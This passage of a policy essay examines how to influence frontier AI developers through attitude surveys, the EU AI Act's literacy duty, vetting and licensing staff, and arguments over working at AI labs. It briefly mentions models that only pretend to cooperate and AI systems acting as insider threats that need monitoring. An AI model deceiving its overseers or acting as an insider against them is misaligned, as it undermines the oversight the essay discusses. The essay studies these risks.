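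O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the second survey for treating researchers as forecasters, hiding their uncertainty and leaving little room for other kinds of concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought assumed an existential-risk perspective. If people who share his objection stayed away, the answers would look gloomier than the field is. Katja Grace, who runs the survey series, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

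The London survey also has sampling problems. Its reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis uses responses from about 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Neither survey describes the norms inside OpenAI or Anthropic, and both predate the AI systems of the past two years.

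Still, the results suggest how Baum's advice on framing might work in practice. Most researchers already accept that AI can hurt people. Almost all respondents to the London survey agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Their concern is mostly about what people will do with the technology, so a course that begins with fraud and misinformation should meet less resistance than one that begins with extinction. More recent forecasts also suggest that people can expect serious harm without believing in extinction. In May and June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), whose panel wasn't limited to developers, gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

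The gentler framing, which focuses on misuse, gives engineers good reasons to secure a model and control who uses it, but much less reason to check whether the model is only pretending to cooperate. To get engineers to look for that, a programme will have to teach them about it directly, however unpopular the topic is.

Beliefs about what is inevitable may matter as much as beliefs about danger. Tech Brew (2025) reports that researchers in the London survey who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. A developer who thinks somebody will build AGI anyway has an excuse to ignore almost any norm of restraint. Lessons on the harms of AI wouldn't weaken that excuse, but evidence that researchers in other fields had successfully held back might.

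### The European Union's literacy duty

A law can also try to change what people know and care about, though Baum treats rules and motives as separate tools. One such rule is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which applied from February 2025. It covers "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them at work. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* guidance explained that both had to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. National authorities were due to start enforcing this on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2025).

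The law changed a week before that date. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal to replace the duty with encouragement. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was a compromise. Companies still have a duty, but it is now to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to Cooley (2026), the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

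The penalties were weak from the start. Data Protection Report (2025) noted that the Act set no specific fine for breaking the literacy rule, though member states could introduce their own, and that authorities would probably take poor literacy into account when a company broke another part of the Act. A company can now comply by making a reasonable effort, and an inspector would find it hard to prove that it hadn't.

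The duty also has little to do with the people who train frontier models. The Act defines literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition doesn't require them to care about those harms. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market. A frontier company that sells in Europe still has a duty towards its staff, but the Act largely doesn't cover the months when researchers train and test a new model, which is when their judgement matters most.

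Even so, the history of Article 4 illustrates Baum's theory well. The European Union says in the new regulation that "experience shared by stakeholders" had shown strict literacy obligations to be unsuitable for some companies, and that data pointed to an extra burden, especially on smaller ones. It also says literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions. Businesses reacted badly to an extrinsic measure, though they got the law changed rather than defying it as Baum's flag burners would have. Legislators softened the measure before anyone had enforced it, and their official justification appealed to companies' own motives.

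### Pay, competition and willing compliance

The main objection to norms and ethics training is that developers with good values still answer to managers, own shares in the company and compete with rivals. A norm that barely affects profits probably wasn't needed much, and if a norm reduces profits substantially, the company will find somebody willing to break it. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests even though its engineers said they disapproved.

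Some evidence suggests that people in industry have slightly different norms. Tech Brew reports that 25% of the AI industry workers in the London survey thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics who study AI sided with the public. But the survey can't show how much of this gap comes from working in industry and how much from the kind of people who choose to work there.

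Baum would probably reply that rules have the same weakness. Volkswagen was bound by a law as well as a norm, and it used software designed to fool the inspectors. Inspectors of AI models would depend even more on the people they were inspecting. A company's own staff know which tests they left out, which results looked odd and whether somebody trained the model on the test questions. They will volunteer this information if they believe in the purpose of a rule, but will answer only what the inspector asks if they think it's a bureaucratic nuisance.

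This is a good but limited reply, because it shows only that rules work better with willing staff, not that willing staff make rules unnecessary. Volkswagen ended up paying $30 billion, and a penalty that large gives even a carmaker with no interest in ethics a reason to comply. How much enforcement can achieve against unwilling companies depends on what inspectors can find out for themselves, which is a practical question about AI testing rather than psychology.

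A law can also hold back a company's rivals, whereas a company that holds back because its own staff insist on it may fall behind. A norm could do the same only if it spread through the whole profession, so that careless companies struggled to hire, which is the pressure Karnofsky described. That would require agreement among a large share of a small and very well-paid group, but at most 7% of researchers in the London survey put existential risk or control over AI at the top of their worries. Engineers in other fields can lose their licence for breaking professional standards, which is partly why some people want to license AI developers as well as persuade them.

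Norms seem most useful for precautions that place little burden on a company and that an inspector would never see. For example, an engineer decides whether to mention a strange result, and someone designing a safety test decides how hard to make it. No regulator could write a rule for every such choice, and choosing well gives rivals little advantage.

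## The case for vetting and licensing the people who build advanced AI

A professional norm can do a lot of good even if a few people ignore it, but a company can lose its most dangerous model through one employee. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Advocates of vetting conclude that some people, however skilled, should have no access to the most powerful models, and that companies should select staff for trustworthiness as well as talent.

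Supporters of vetting worry about insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects official American definitions, which are broader and include people who do damage through carelessness or by mistake. The difference matters for vetting because a background check can reveal problems such as a gambling debt, but careless people often have clean records.

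### What vetting can and can't prevent

Theft is the best-documented danger. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets to help China. They also describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A thorough identity check might have exposed the North Koreans. The Google engineer was a genuine employee, so stopping him probably depended on noticing what he did after he joined.

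An insider could also sabotage a model by tampering with its training or switching off its safeguards. Vetting before hiring helps against both sabotage and theft because it may reveal who has a motive. It helps much less against carelessness, where limiting access and watching how people work are more useful.

Vetting does almost nothing to prevent harmful decisions that management makes openly. A chief executive who releases a model before the safety tests are finished could pass every background check. So could the Volkswagen engineers who wrote the cheating software, because they were serving their employer rather than betraying it. Vetting mainly affects who can copy or alter a model, and hardly affects which models a company trains or when it releases them.

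It also covers only people. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models can now do the same kinds of damage as a human insider, because government agencies have given them access to classified networks, and that agencies should test and monitor the models accordingly.

### Checks, access and continued review

Most technology companies check a new employee's criminal record and previous jobs. According to Gekker and colleagues, the investigation for an American security clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Investigators look for dishonesty and for weaknesses that somebody else could exploit, such as debts that make a person easier to bribe.

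The most detailed plan for AI companies comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with the companies' own security staff. The task force wants the companies to be able to withstand the world's most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Its March draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), gives every job in a company one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job comes to the most powerful models. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company would interview both candidates for the top two levels and their referees.

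The obligations increase with access. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

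Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether companies will need the government's help. An employer can ask about foreign contacts but can't look them up in intelligence files. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that a company could use thorough vetting as evidence that its staff are unlikely to misuse a model. But it warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

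### Proposals for AI companies

American policy has mostly offered AI companies help with vetting without requiring it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, and these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an AI Security Playbook that covers insider threats and clearances. The provision would require the government to write the playbook but wouldn't require companies to screen anyone.

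Section 1627 of the 2026 defence authorisation bill comes closer to imposing a duty. Gekker and colleagues cite it as an example of how Congress could set security requirements, including protection against insiders, for companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense. They say it does not specify which companies the president could designate or how the government would enforce the rules. The requirements would not apply to companies without a defence contract.

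Experts seem to regard vetting as useful but not urgent. The agenda draws on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. They ranked government-style background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

Excluding foreigners is a cruder alternative to vetting individuals. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

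Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published the following month, argues for judging people by their individual ties and the access they need. It notes that American arms-export rules already let some companies do this by looking for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business interests there or continuing contact with a government's agents. Under its proposal, most AI company staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would need a closer check, and the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest checks.

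This rule is much better than a ban, but nationality still matters under it. A researcher from Shanghai who visits her parents every year has regular travel and continuing contacts, and one from Ohio probably doesn't. Just Security also accepts that the policy under the arms-export rules is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so companies may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests whatever their personal ties.

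State law can also make vetting harder. In California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an outside investigation must tell the candidate what it covers and let them request a copy. This sensibly protects candidates from false accusations, but a suspected spy could use it to learn what investigators know. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, though the employee would then find it harder to dispute a mistake.

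### What happened with nuclear weapons

The American military has screened the people who handle its nuclear weapons since the early 1960s, through its Personnel Reliability Program. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how it works. A candidate goes through a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview with the officer who decides whether to certify them. Supervisors and medical staff then keep watching for problems, and the officer can suspend or permanently remove anyone whose reliability is in doubt. Removal isn't meant as a punishment, and the programme encourages people to step aside when ill or under strain. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), everyone selected now takes drug tests, and some staff in nuclear command and control face random polygraph examinations.

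Abrams (1991) reports in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the programme permanently removed about 66,000 people between 1975 and 1990, or 2.6% to 5% of its members each year. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals, alcohol for 11% and negligence for 8%. Most of the others involved crimes, erratic behaviour or a poor attitude.

It also missed people whom almost any screening programme should catch. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men with certificates and links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State were involved in seven killings and two suicides. One of the killers belonged to a crew that would have carried out orders to fire their submarine's 24 nuclear missiles. The navy reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with how it had screened him.

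Two of the cases had warning signs. A young marine who shot himself in a guard tower had talked about killing himself, but GAO reports that his colleagues thought he was joking. A sailor who killed three people had been drinking heavily, carrying an unregistered gun and claiming to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on continued review, because the people who see an employee most are often the least willing to report them.

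More recent failures look similar. Airmen who guarded nuclear missiles in Wyoming ran a drug ring that supplied LSD, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2018). They went undetected for months, until one of them slipped up on social media. The Air Force disciplined fourteen people.

The programme has also excluded many people who posed no lasting danger. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* describes an Air Force review in early 2016 of 3,167 security staff whom the programme had removed or rejected. The Air Force found that 2,628 of them, or 83%, could qualify. Some of the original decisions were not mistakes, because the people had since recovered from medical problems. The Air Force also had a reason to be lenient, since it was short of qualified guards.

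GAO also reports that inspections had become so focused on records that units spent their time preparing for inspectors. Some units suspended people from nuclear duties for every off-base medical appointment, and inspectors criticised forms filled in with the wrong colour ink. An AI company that had to prove its vetting was thorough could easily end up focusing on paperwork in the same way.

### Why nobody knows how much screening deters

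Nobody has set off an American nuclear weapon without authorization, but this can't all be credited to screening, because a launch also takes several people and the right codes. The effect of screening is hard to measure, since no government would leave some of its missile crews unscreened for comparison, and spies who decide not to apply leave no record.

The rate of removals fell from between 4% and 5% a year in 1975–83 to about 3% by 1990. That could mean that screening had improved and was keeping unsuitable people out, or that supervisors had stopped looking. Abrams thinks the main cause was the introduction of drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981, since removals for drugs fell while those for alcohol rose. This is plausible, but it would be evidence that the programme deterred drug use, not espionage. Abrams goes too far in treating the 1,900 removals in 1990 as a minimum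 for how many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. That figure counts the people the programme found over a year, some of whom merely had a poor attitude, and doesn't measure how many it missed.

Vetting is milder for people who work with dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that handle organisms such as the anthrax bacterium, and the FBI checks each applicant's records against restrictions in federal law. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. A review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General judged the FBI's management of the checks effective and noted that anyone who is barred can appeal.

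The programme reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no staff deaths, and no known illness among the public, since 2003. But it also registers the laboratories and carried out 196 inspections in 2024, so much of this record may be due to better safety practices. The small number of refusals is just as hard to interpret. People who know they fall into a prohibited category have little reason to apply, but a spy with a clean record would pass.

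### Five dangerous people among ten thousand

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 staff and five of them are dangerous. It uses a check that catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The check would catch four of the five dangerous people and miss one. It would also flag about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be dangerous.

Dangerous people are so rare that most of the people a check flags would probably be innocent. Suppose that 5 people in 10,000 are dangerous and the check catches four of them. For even half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the check could flag only four of the 9,995 innocent people, an error rate of 0.04%. No method of judging character is likely to be that accurate. The real figures are unknown, and Martin and Mercer say that many practices in personnel security rest on limited empirical evidence.

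The company therefore can't treat a flag as proof. It could give all 504 flagged people a second check of the same quality, which would leave about 25 innocent people and three of the dangerous ones. That list is more manageable, but two dangerous people would by then have passed. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may clear the same good liar or flag the same innocent researcher for having family abroad.

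Reducing the number of people with access works better than repeating the check. If only 200 people can reach the weights, the same check would wrongly flag about ten of them, few enough for the company to investigate each case properly. The company could also move someone to other work without ending their career, which makes a mistake less harmful. A spy would try to become one of the 200, so the company would still need rules that apply to everybody. Requiring two people for every sensitive operation protects the company from a dangerous employee who passed the check, even if it doesn't know who that is.

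An AI company would struggle to cope with removals at the nuclear programme's rate. If it had 10,000 employees, it would remove between 260 and 500 a year. The military can give the people it removes other duties, but an AI company might lose them to a rival with lower standards.

### Licensing AI developers

A licence could stop people from escaping one employer's standards by moving to another. Doctors must earn a degree, pass exams, work under supervision and register with a board before they can practise, and the board can later withdraw their licence. A similar board for AI might require a licence to lead a large training run, handle the weights of a powerful model or approve the results of a safety test.

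Such a licence would cover competence and conduct as well as loyalty, so it could influence some decisions that vetting can't. If a company needed a licensed engineer's signature before releasing a model, a manager couldn't simply find someone less scrupulous to sign, because every licensed engineer would risk the same penalty. An engineer who refused could also cite a professional duty instead of having to win an argument about AI risk.

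Licensing AI developers is difficult mainly because the field has no agreed body of knowledge for an exam to cover. A structural engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold, using methods that other engineers accept, but nobody has an equally reliable method for telling whether a model is only pretending to cooperate. An exam might test whatever the leading companies were doing when the licensing board wrote it, and make it harder for newcomers to try something better.

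A narrower licence would partly avoid this. There is already reasonable agreement about how to protect sensitive files, keep honest records of tests and report accidents, and a board could punish fraud or gross negligence without settling how to make AI safe. The pathogen programme suggests that such a licence would be feasible to administer, since it covers nearly 9,000 people, not far short of the 11,000 who work for the four leading AI companies. But the programme only checks people's records and does not test their knowledge. Engineering licences are also an imperfect model, because many American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. An AI board that copied this exemption would leave out the people it was meant to cover.

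### Foreign researchers and dissenters

Strict screening could drive away the people the companies most want. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, though probably still a large one. China would welcome many of those excluded, so the United States would lose their skills by trying to protect its secrets. Even citizens may prefer an employer that doesn't ask about their debts and medical history. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive security can slow research and put off talented recruits.

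Defenders of vetting reply that most staff would face only light checks. This is convincing as long as few staff hold sensitive roles. But the nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent because it requires every member to be an American citizen. Anyone who proposes copying it should say whether they would keep the citizenship requirement.

A more troubling problem is that screening could select for obedience. The nuclear programme's essential requirements include a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons", and 15% of the removals Abrams counted were for attitude. This makes some sense for a missile crew, whose job is to carry out lawful orders. But an AI company needs some employees who doubt that it should be building the technology so quickly, since they may be the most likely to notice a danger. The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt from federal security standards lists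 persistent disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers as possible warning signs of an insider crime, but an employee who has spent months objecting to an unsafe release could show both.

The official literature doesn't always distinguish disloyal insiders from those who act on conscience. Pistillo and colleagues' examples of harmful insiders include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed secrets to a foreign power, and Chelsea Manning, who sent classified files to a news outlet. Both broke the rules on access, and a security officer has to worry about both kinds of insider. But an AI company that screened out everyone with Manning's willingness to expose wrongdoing would also lose people who might report a dangerous model to the authorities.

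Written criteria would help. The company could ask about secret payments, false statements and unauthorised copying, and exclude opinions about AI or the company's leaders. Vague criteria leave plenty of room for prejudice, and in 1992 GAO found that the nuclear programme's criteria gave officers little guidance on how serious or recent a problem had to be. An employee who loses access should be able to appeal to somebody outside the company, as scientists who work with pathogens can appeal to the FBI. Otherwise, managers whom the employee has criticised could decide whether that employee is trustworthy. Laws that protect staff who report dangers would help too.

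## The case for refusing to work for AI companies

Recruiting, training and vetting people for AI companies makes sense only if conscientious people ought to work there. Some of the people most worried about AI think conscientious people should refuse to. They would turn down a job even at a company that seemed careful, and the strictest among them would turn down even a job in safety research.

Joe Rogero's *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) sets out this position most fully. Rogero, a former reliability engineer, works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), previously Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. When software engineers ask him whether to join a frontier company, he always says no. He supports many kinds of safety research, though he expects most to fail, and he would like people to do it somewhere that isn't trying to build AGI.

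In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, tells people who already work at AI companies to quit. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* focuses on safety researchers.

Opponents of working for AI companies make four independent arguments: safety staff speed up AI development, no company has a plan that one more researcher could fix, pay and colleagues change employees' judgement, and respected staff make a company look more trustworthy than it is.

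### Whether safety staff speed up AI

Rogero argues that most safety work inside the companies either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to carry on, though he doesn't expect managers to force safety researchers into capabilities work. One common research plan, having AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems, depends on building systems as able as human researchers. Learning how a model works internally could show engineers how to make the next one more efficient.

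*Safetywashing* (2024) gives this complaint some statistical support. The paper compared dozens of models on standard safety tests, called benchmarks. Scores on many of these tests rose closely in line with the models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. A team that improves its score may simply have built a stronger model. But a careful recruit can respond by choosing a safety problem that doesn't go away as models grow.

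Speeding up AI matters because some problems take years to solve however much help there is. One of the eleven respondents in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* imagines a problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If disaster came five years after the first AGI, researchers could do half the work in that time. They would need ten years before AGI to do the other half, and bringing AGI forward by a year would take away one of those ten years.

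Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of the argument, since it made models both easier to steer and more useful. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI until the start of 2021 and defends that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Researchers eventually need to train systems whose actions people can't easily judge, and he thinks it's hard to make progress on that before the simple version works. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so a year of preparation now would be worth less than a year later. In a footnote he added later, he makes a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

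Christiano's post also argued that human feedback didn't yet matter much to companies' profits. A commenter disagreed, saying that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could talk to it, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also suspected that someone else would have done it anyway, since the team behind ChatGPT would probably have found something equally good. He guessed that adding $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks.

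*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, criticizes Christiano's reasoning more generally. It argues that progress grows exponentially at first, so a small early push has large consequences later, and that if every safety researcher excused a small push, the pushes would soon add up.

The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. If capability doubles every year and a discovery brings today's models forward by a week, every later model also arrives only a week early, even though the difference in capability grows over time. More time is lost only if the discovery also raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting investors. A lasting 2% increase in the growth rate would make a system that was ten years away arrive about ten weeks early.

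But Conjecture is right that small accelerations add up. If a hundred safety-minded researchers each brought AGI forward by three days, everyone would have ten months less to prepare.

### What happened with Anthropic

Anthropic is an uncomfortable example for both sides. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a 2021 Financial Times report that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction once Microsoft had invested $1 billion. In 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* warned that rapid progress might trigger races in which companies or countries deployed untrustworthy systems. The company now leads such a race, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned, he said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

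Anthropic did hold back at first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it had a version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and didn't release it for fear of starting an arms race. He called this "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). That is Amodei's own account, but Carlsmith also believes the company took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, and notes that some early investors seem to have thought Anthropic was committed to staying behind it. The restraint made very little difference to the timing, because the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

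Opponents argue that a company's good intentions weaken when it has to stay near the front to survive. Carlsmith thinks the world would be worse off without Anthropic, but he admits that judging this requires imagining what all its staff would be doing instead. They might have stayed at OpenAI and improved the models of a company he trusts less. If they had gone to universities, nonprofits and governments, OpenAI would have had one fewer rival and outside safety research would be much stronger. Nobody knows which would have happened.

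Refusing or quitting a job at an AI company slows AI down only if the person doesn't then build AI somewhere else. Anthropic's founders, for example, quit a company they disagreed with and started another frontier company.

### Whether someone else would take the job

People often defend working at an AI company by saying that somebody else would do the job if they didn't. For this argument from replaceability to work, the recruit must believe that a replacement would advance capabilities just as far but do less for safety. Rogero doubts that the recruit would do much for safety either, given the commercial pressure. He also wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job.

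Companies' competition for top AI researchers in 2026 suggests that they can't easily replace them with other applicants. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group who can command extraordinary pay and choose between companies. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Lilian Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, becoming the fourth of that start-up's founders to leave within a year.

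Movement of staff between companies hides the effect of a refusal but doesn't cancel it. If a candidate turns Anthropic down and Anthropic hires someone from Google instead, Anthropic has lost nothing, but Google has a vacancy. Google may fill it by hiring from Meta, and so on, until some company leaves a post empty or promotes someone less able, which makes the industry as a whole slightly weaker. Refusing a junior engineering job, however, probably changes almost nothing, because so many people could do it nearly as well.

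The anonymous experts who advised 80,000 Hours disagreed about how much one person matters. One noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so an extra researcher made the field bigger by one part in 6,000. Another said that the best researchers and engineers account for large amounts of progress single-handedly. Both may be right about different people, in which case refusal matters most for the people companies most want to hire, although any safety work those people did would also be the hardest to replace.

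Some people plan to join an AI company only long enough to learn. One of the experts thought this was reasonable early in a career, because the skills a junior employee gained would probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities did harm. Rogero used to agree, but he now thinks that anyone a frontier company would hire as a machine-learning researcher could already do high-quality research elsewhere.

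Elmore's case hardly depends on any of this. When a commenter asked what would happen if safety-minded staff left en masse, she said that almost nothing would change at the companies. Someone else asked why the companies paid these people so much if they made no difference, and a third commenter suggested that the staff might be making the products more profitable without making them safer. But if their departure would change almost nothing, it wouldn't slow AI down much either. Elmore hopes instead to gain the people who leave, since they could speak freely and campaign for regulation.

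### When a recruit does more harm than good

According to Rogero, no company has outlined a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, and he doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much. He would judge a company by whether it could notice its efforts were failing and stop, and he thinks all the major ones fail this test. Carlsmith agrees that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan. The most promising plan he has written down amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and working through the details made him more pessimistic.

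The lack of a plan can also be a reason to join. One commenter on Rogero's post asked how the companies would ever align their models without people who know how. Rogero answered that capabilities staff could apply a good enough method if outsiders published one. Another commenter thought he was giving up too easily, and argued that if the companies had even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement.

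A critic of the companies accepted the 20% for the sake of argument, but weighed the improvement against the harm of speeding up AI. If nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving the problem, the critic claimed, then a recruit who sped up AI enough to lower that chance by 0.0025 percentage points would have done net harm.

The critic didn't explain this figure, but it follows if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough to prevent catastrophe. Raising the companies' chance of success by 0.01 points helps only when the nonprofits fail, which is 20% of the time, so it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 points. Lowering the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points matters only when the companies fail, which is 80% of the time, so it raises the risk by the same amount. If the nonprofits' chance falls by more than that, the overall risk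 rises.

The answer depends heavily on the nonprofits' chance of success. If that chance were 10% instead of 80%, the recruit could lower it by about 0.011 points before doing net harm, more than four times as much. The calculation also assumes that the companies would adopt an outside solution, which someone inside would probably have to arrange.

The harm from speeding up AI may be easier to think about in days. Suppose a recruit's safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, but hiring the recruit also makes dangerous AI arrive slightly sooner. Whether the hire is worthwhile depends on how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk.

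| Reduction in risk from an extra year of preparation | Speed-up at which the recruit breaks even | Net effect if the recruit speeds AI up by one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7.3 days | Risk falls by 0.009 points |
| 2 points | 1.8 days | Risk falls by 0.005 points |
| 10 points | 9 hours | Risk rises by 0.017 points |

Most employees probably speed AI up by much less than a day. If the 11,000 people at the four leading companies together brought it forward by five years, each would account for about four hours on average, and a safety engineer with that effect would do more good than harm in every row. Someone who brought it forward by three days, roughly Christiano's estimate for himself, would do net harm in the bottom two rows unless their safety work achieved more than 0.01 points.

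But 0.01 points is a generous guess for one person. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the break-even times are also a tenth as long, and even four hours is too much in the last row. An employee whose work does nothing for safety has no benefit to offset the harm.

Counting days also ignores how safety research affects whether a system is sold. *When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that a system that sometimes fails catastrophically may not be profitable. Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally killed a baby, for example. Research that removed the obvious failures could therefore get a system into use while subtler dangers remained.

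The commenter who defended the companies complained that Rogero's advice sounds like common sense for anyone who fears AI, but depends on a controversial belief that companies will fail where nonprofits could succeed. The arithmetic mostly supports this complaint. Someone who shares all of Rogero's fears could still reasonably take a safety job at an AI company if they think outsiders have little chance of success or that extra time would achieve little.

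### Pay, colleagues and judgement

In 2016 Elmore still supported putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to influence. She thinks ChatGPT changed that by making the product extremely valuable. In her view, a single recruit to a company of a thousand people, with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, now has no hope of changing it, and "the influence goes entirely the other way".

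A commenter who took no side on her conclusion added that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, since influence has to balance out across a group. A newcomer with a thousand colleagues is unlikely to influence them more than they influence the newcomer.

One expert who advised 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and conformity. Another said that someone might join to learn, make friends with AI researchers, come to admire the systems and end up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

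Some insiders haven't changed their minds about the danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Elmore could answer that Hubinger still works there, and that a job can change what people are willing to do without changing what they believe. To find out how common either effect is, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined, because optimists are also more likely to apply.

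Money makes this worse. One reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, when someone who helps assess its models could lose a huge sum by concluding that further training was unsafe. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. The commenter who made the point about influence suggested that employees live well below their salary, save most of the rest and announce in advance which events would make them leave. A public promise seems especially useful, since other people can hold an employee to it after the employee's views have shifted.

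Outsiders face pressures too. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued with Elmore at length, thinks that people who want jobs in AI policy have even more reason to watch what they say than people involved with the companies. A commenter on Rogero's post observed that nonprofits also offer enjoyable work, so their researchers could also be accused of believing what suits them. This is fair, but nonprofits usually can't offer their staff shares that gain value as AI advances.

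### Lending the company a good name

Ellen calls the last argument "safety-washing". A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic people for capabilities work, lobby politicians and attract customers. Elmore worries more that people stop speaking openly, because they have signed agreements that restrict them, hope for a job at one of the companies later, or defer to friends who already work at one.

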